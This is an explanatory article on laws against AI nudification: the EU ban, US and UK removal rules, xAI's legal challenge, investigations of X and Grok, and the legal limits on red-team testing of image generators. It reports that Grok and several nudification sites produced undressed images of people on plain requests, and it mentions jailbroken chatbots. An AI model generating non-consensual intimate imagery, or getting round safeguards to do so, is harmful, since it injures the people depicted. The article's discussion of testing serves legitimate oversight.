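The EU ban is meant to prevent images from being made, while the US Take It Down Act of 2025 focuses on publication. The Act makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, including AI-generated ones. It also requires platforms that host users' content to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The UK now also requires removal within 48 hours, while the EU's rules set no fixed deadline, according to Shultz and colleagues.

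A removal deadline is much easier to enforce than a test of adequate safeguards, because a regulator only has to check when an image was reported and when it was removed. The deadline also applies whether someone made the image with a jailbroken chatbot, a nudification service or a model run at home. But the person depicted normally has to find the image and report it, and people can make many copies within the 48 hours allowed for removal. The deadline also gives the company that runs the generator little reason to improve its safeguards unless it hosts the results too, as happens on X, and it doesn't cover images that are never posted.

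In British law, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 created offences of making, or asking someone else to make, a purported intimate image of an adult without consent, even if the maker never shares it. This settles the legal side of a dispute among philosophers about private deepfakes. The offences are hard to detect because the police will rarely learn of a picture that someone keeps on a home computer. The threat of prosecution may still deter people who use commercial services, which can keep records of their requests.

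xAI has challenged a Minnesota law aimed at nudification technology as a violation of the First Amendment, which protects free speech. American courts generally uphold a law that restricts speech because of its content only if the law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it. Minnesota's supreme court applied that standard in *State v. Casillas* (2020), when it upheld the state's ban on distributing private sexual images without consent.

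That precedent helps Minnesota but does not decide the matter. The older law punished people who distributed particular images, whereas a law against a technology may also prevent lawful uses, such as an adult's edits of her own picture. xAI could argue that the state should punish users who make abusive images rather than ban the tool. The state could reply that it can't find most of those users, and that a generator that undresses people on request is more like a dangerously defective product than a speaker. How narrow the law is therefore matters a great deal, including whether it allows for consent and for providers with good safeguards.

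EU lawmakers expected a similar objection. In recital 14, they accept that the ban interferes with freedom of expression and the freedom to conduct a business. They consider the interference proportionate because the ban covers only realistic pictures of identifiable people, excludes material made with consent, and requires only reasonable and adequate measures from providers of other systems. The ban also excludes bikini pictures, which makes it easier to defend as proportionate but leaves many victims unprotected by the ban.

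### What investigations have established about X and xAI

Regulators in several countries opened investigations after the events of January 2026. *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification But Key Challenges Remain* (Seck and Maier, 2026) reports that authorities began to examine X almost immediately under both the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, and the EU's data protection law. Opening an investigation means that a regulator suspects a breach but has not established one.

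The same applies to the formal investigation that Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened on 12 January 2026. Ofcom set out to examine whether X had assessed the risk of illegal content, protected people in the UK from it and removed it quickly, as the Online Safety Act requires. The investigation covered the social network but not Grok's separate app and website, because the Act covers chatbots only in certain circumstances. Even a final decision against X would therefore provide little evidence about the safeguards on the versions of Grok that people use in private.

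The Privacy Commissioner of Canada has gone further and published findings on X and xAI, the final stage of an investigation under Canadian privacy law. The Commissioner can recommend changes, but only a court can order a company to make them. xAI's answers to the investigators are still the company's own account, even in a final report, but they are informative, particularly where they reflect badly on xAI.

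The EU test now covers several of the matters in these answers, although the ban did not yet apply at the time. X limited the Grok account's image generation to paying users 12 days after xAI says it learned of the non-consensual images, and announced the block on revealing edits after 17 days. The invented editor illustrates how much harm can occur during such a delay.

xAI's complaint about "adversarial users" would be a poor defence under the EU test, which requires providers to allow for foreseeable misuse, and it would not cover the plain requests that succeeded.

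xAI admitted that it could not reliably count the abusive images made with Grok's app and website. A provider can't correct misuse that it doesn't notice, and recital 12 includes abuse detection among the possible safeguards. But detection would require xAI to examine what people make in private, and the EU expects providers to respect privacy law when they follow up on misuse. A provider could reduce this conflict by checking each picture automatically and storing only those flagged.

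### Enforcement in the first days

National authorities and the Commission's AI Office enforce the EU ban. When an AI system is built into a very large platform, as Grok is built into X, the Commission has the powers of the supervising authority. People can complain to the authorities or go directly to court. Germany's enforcer is the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal network agency, which according to Köver has received more than 40 new posts for its work on the AI Act. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reports that a week before the ban took effect, 81 members of the European Parliament warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework to enforce it.

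On the first day, the European Commission also sent requests for information under the Digital Services Act to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta, asking how they keep nudification apps from spreading through their services. The requests do not accuse the companies of wrongdoing.

Dedicated services had mostly ignored the deadline. *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis and Shultz, 2026) found that nine of the ten most-visited nudification websites were still accessible in Germany and Italy on the morning of 2 December. The ten received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October, about a sixth of their worldwide total. Their main safeguards appeared to be checkboxes and pop-up warnings that asked users to confirm they had consent.

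The journalists then uploaded a photorealistic AI-generated picture of a person to ten sites. None rejected it because of its content, eight began to undress the person without payment, and six showed a nude result for free. At least two of the sites sent photographs to an open-weight model that another company had developed for general use. These services show why the ban covers intended purpose separately. Their operators sell what other companies try to block, so users don't need to jailbreak them and better refusal training wouldn't solve the problem.

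The journalists used a synthetic picture of a nonexistent person to avoid sexualising a real one without consent. The ban protects identifiable people, so the test can't prove that any site broke the law. A site could detect that a face is synthetic and treat real faces differently, though nothing in the results suggests that these sites do.

### How testers can stay within the law

For adult images, testers can solve this problem with volunteers, as Reuters did with its own reporters. Mantzarlis proposes a safe harbour, a legal guarantee against penalties, for testers who use real images donated for the purpose. Without one, Mantzarlis argues, regulators will need full access to how nudification services process uploads. Donors would have to agree specifically to sexual manipulation of their pictures. A dishonest service might keep the results, so testers would be wise to use few donors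 and tell them about that risk.

Testing for child sexual abuse material is much more restricted, because nobody can consent to it and a tester who gets past a safeguard may commit a crime by creating illegal material. This encourages developers to test indirectly, for instance by checking whether a language model refuses a written request or whether a filter blocks it before any image is generated. Indirect tests reveal less about the image generator itself, which matters most for open-weight models because users can run them without the filters.

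The European Union's ban on systems that generate child abuse material does not apply where national law recognises a "without right" defence, which covers people with a legitimate reason for an act that would otherwise be a crime. Recital 13 gives the example of red-teaming and evaluation to check compliance with the ban. The recital doesn't create the defence where national law lacks it, so a research group working in several countries would need to check the law in each before starting.

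In November 2025 the British government proposed changing the law so that it could authorise AI developers and child-safety organisations to test whether models can produce such material. Authorisation would give named testers more certainty than a defence they would have to raise after an arrest, but it would not cover independent researchers whom the government has not approved.

Legal permission also affects how much a provider can prove. To show with 95% confidence that a safeguard fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, a tester needs about 3,000 attempts without a single failure. With adult volunteers, this takes time and money. With child abuse material, a tester without a legal defence could be committing an offence at the first failure, so the provider may have to rely on indirect evidence for its most important safeguard. Even where the state permits testing, companies' terms of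 service can still forbid outsiders from doing it, and the EU ban does not require providers to admit independent researchers.
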